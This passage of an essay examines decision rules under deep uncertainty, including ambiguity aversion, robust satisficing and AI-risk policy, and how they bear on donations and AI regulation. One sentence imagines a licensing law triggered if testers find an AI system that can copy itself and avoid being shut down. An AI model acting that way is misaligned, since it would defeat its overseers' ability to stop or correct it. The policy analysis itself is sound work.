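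Greaves and MacAskill strengthen their case by arguing that even if no available project beats bednets, society could fund research into which ones might, provided that later governments or philanthropists act on the results. It could also invest money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. They think a 2% annual chance of such a fund failing is pessimistic, and they expect investments to grow by more than 2% a year. With real returns of 5% and a 2% chance of failure each year, the fund's expected value would grow about 17-fold in a century, although it would have only a 13% chance of lasting that long. They conclude that anyone who calls the far future intractable must be nearly certain that no good opportunity exists or ever will.

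This is a strong reply to someone who merely doubts today's projects. It is weaker if the main danger is AI that arrives within ten years, because a fund for the next century would come too late. The study in the example is also unrealistically informative. Researchers can't observe how much $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction, so real studies would probably change the donor's credence much less.

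Research may still be worthwhile when an estimate is arbitrary. The estimate may be arbitrary only because nobody has looked for evidence yet, in which case research might do the most good. But the funder can't calculate how much good, because that requires a credence that the study will succeed, and that credence may also be arbitrary.

### Preferring known odds

Some people would choose bednets even if the two options had the same expected value, because the odds that bednets work are better known. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and the standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You bet on a colour and win $100 if you draw a ball of that colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, although they have no reason to think their colour is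 rarer in the second.

One model of this gives a weight of α to the worst expected value in a person's range and 1 − α to the best. If someone thinks the chance of winning from the second urn is between 40% and 60%, they value the bet at

(1 − α) × $60 + α × $40 = $60 − $20α

The first urn is worth $50, so they prefer it if α is above 0.5. The donor who thinks $100 of AI spending saves between −10 and 10 lives would value the spending at 10 − 20α lives. If α is 0.6, that is a loss of two lives, and bednets are clearly better.

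Greaves and MacAskill reject ambiguity aversion as irrational, though some philosophers disagree. They also argue that ambiguity aversion wouldn't favour bednets if donors applied it correctly. The donor above dislikes ambiguity about the difference they make, but an altruist should care about how the world turns out, and an action with very ambiguous effects can reduce ambiguity about that.

Suppose you already hold a bet that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from Ellsberg's second urn, and you can add a free $100 bet on black from either urn. If you choose the second urn and the same draw settles both bets, you get $100 whatever happens. Nobody knows the odds that the added bet will pay, but adding it removes all ambiguity about how much you will receive.

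AI spending could work the same way. If the risk of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20%, and a programme would remove 1% of that risk, the programme lowers it by between 0.001 and 0.2 percentage points. The size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of 200, but the remaining risk is between 0.099% and 19.8%, a slightly narrower range than before. If the programme might instead raise the risk by 1% of its value, the top of the range becomes 20.2%, so the reply works only if the spending is unlikely to backfire.

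*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that what someone should do can depend on which of the two kinds of aversion they have. In one example, Catalina can befriend politicians before an election, and will later be able to improve the country in proportion to how well she knows the winners. If she wants to be sure of making a difference, she should divide her time between the two parties. If she dislikes ambiguity about how the country will fare, she should probably befriend only the party that would govern worse, because the country would need her help most if that party won.

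Donors who avoid ambiguity about their own effect can also do worse as a group. Suppose two donors each choose one of Ellsberg's urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. The first donor wins if the ball from their urn is black, and the second wins if it is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save the equivalent of 10.5 lives. But if each thinks their chance of winning with that urn is between 40% and 60%, and α is above 0.62, both choose the known urn and save ten.

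Greaves and colleagues conclude that such donors aren't acting purely out of benevolence, though they may reasonably want their own lives to be meaningful. The example depends on the two bets being perfect opposites. If a thousand donors all fund AI safety research and it turns out to speed up dangerous AI, they will all do harm. Acting as a group removes ambiguity only if the donors fund projects that would succeed in different circumstances.

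### Options that do acceptably on many models

Engineers and policy analysts often have to make decisions, such as how high to build a sea wall, when they can't agree on the probabilities. Many of them recommend robust satisficing, or choosing an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of models instead of the one that does best on a single model. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether this makes sense as a general rule.

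In a 2000 study, Robalino and Lempert compared ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They simulated the economy under 1,611 combinations of assumptions about things like energy costs and how people adopt new technology. For each policy, they measured how far it fell short of the best one under the same assumptions. A carbon tax combined with technology subsidies did better than a tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of both severe climate damage and an economy that departs from the textbook model.

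Mogensen and Thorstad compare the models to voters. Choosing the option that is best on the most models makes the result depend on how the options are listed. Suppose a tax is best on 40% of the models and a mixture of tax and subsidies is best on 60%. If the mixture is split into a generous version and a modest one, each might be best on 30%, and the tax would win. Under robust satisficing, a model counts as a vote for every option that is good enough on it, so two similar options don't take votes from each other.

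For this to work, "good enough" has to mean the same thing whatever the other options are. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard to the usual one, which measures how far an option falls short of the best available. They think a fixed standard also suits catastrophes better, since the Earth becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

In the earlier example, grants A and B each save ten lives on a different probability function and none on the other, while C saves four on both and splitting the money between A and B saves five on both. If saving three lives is good enough, C and the split are acceptable on both functions, but A and B are each acceptable on only one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that one could then use other criteria to choose among the acceptable options, such as ruling out any that is worse than another on every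 function, which would favour splitting the money. But if the standard were six lives, A and B would each be acceptable on one function, and C and the split on neither, so the rule avoids relying on an arguable probability only by relying on a standard that is also arguable.

The rule may not avoid probabilities either. Saying that an option is acceptable on "more" models requires a way to count or weigh the models, and the weights look a lot like probabilities. If they are, one could use them to average the models into a single estimate, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights needn't be probabilities if no one model is correct and the evidence supports only the whole set. They admit that this fits badly with analysts' habit of calling the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a right answer. The reply also doesn't help when the rule compares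 possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. They conclude only that the rule deserves more study and that another voting method might be better.

A fixed standard also suits large policies better than small grants. Suppose a government considers an existential risk acceptable if it is below 1% per century, and its models give estimates from 0.1% to 20%. A $1 billion programme that removed one-hundredth of the risk would bring it below the threshold only in models that put it between 1% and about 1.01%. In all the other models, the programme would have no value under the standard, although it might be well worth the money.

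### Policy when the risk is in dispute

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation to governments. They demand public justification for policies, and accordingly favor ones that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader objected that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and that policies should help in that case too.

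Many policies would pass both tests, but a policy can help in a dangerous world without being adequate for it. The table gives invented net benefits for two measures.

| Measure | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI accidents and improving cyber defences | +1 | +10 |
| Strict licensing of powerful AI | −5 | +100 |

Only accident reporting meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition. But if the risk is serious, a government that chose reporting over licensing would give up nine-tenths of the available benefit. Licensing is better on average if the chance that the risk is serious is above about 6%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% will therefore disagree about licensing, though both can support reporting. That shared support is a good reason to start with reporting, but it doesn't settle whether to add licensing.

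Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should respond faster to new evidence. For instance, a legislature could pass a licensing law that takes effect only if testers find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious, licensing now is worth 5.5 on average. A law that waits for a warning does no harm if the risk is negligible, assuming no false alarms, and is worth on average 10 times the chance that the warning comes in time. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is above 55%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

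They give less attention to the possibility that forecasts are too low because they think people who use high forecasts to argue for restrictions should have to defend them. That is reasonable for judging whether a ban is legitimate. But a government that wants to know what might happen if it does nothing needs to worry about errors in both directions.

A low forecast can also mislead if the forecaster assumed that people would act to reduce the risk. Another reader of the essay gives the example of an asteroid that we would certainly deflect. The chance that it kills everyone is close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. The reader thinks this problem is worse for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway and nobody can say what "no action" would look like. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 0.1% may be expecting governments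 to regulate it. A government deciding whether to regulate would therefore need two estimates from that forecaster, the risk with the regulation and the risk without it.
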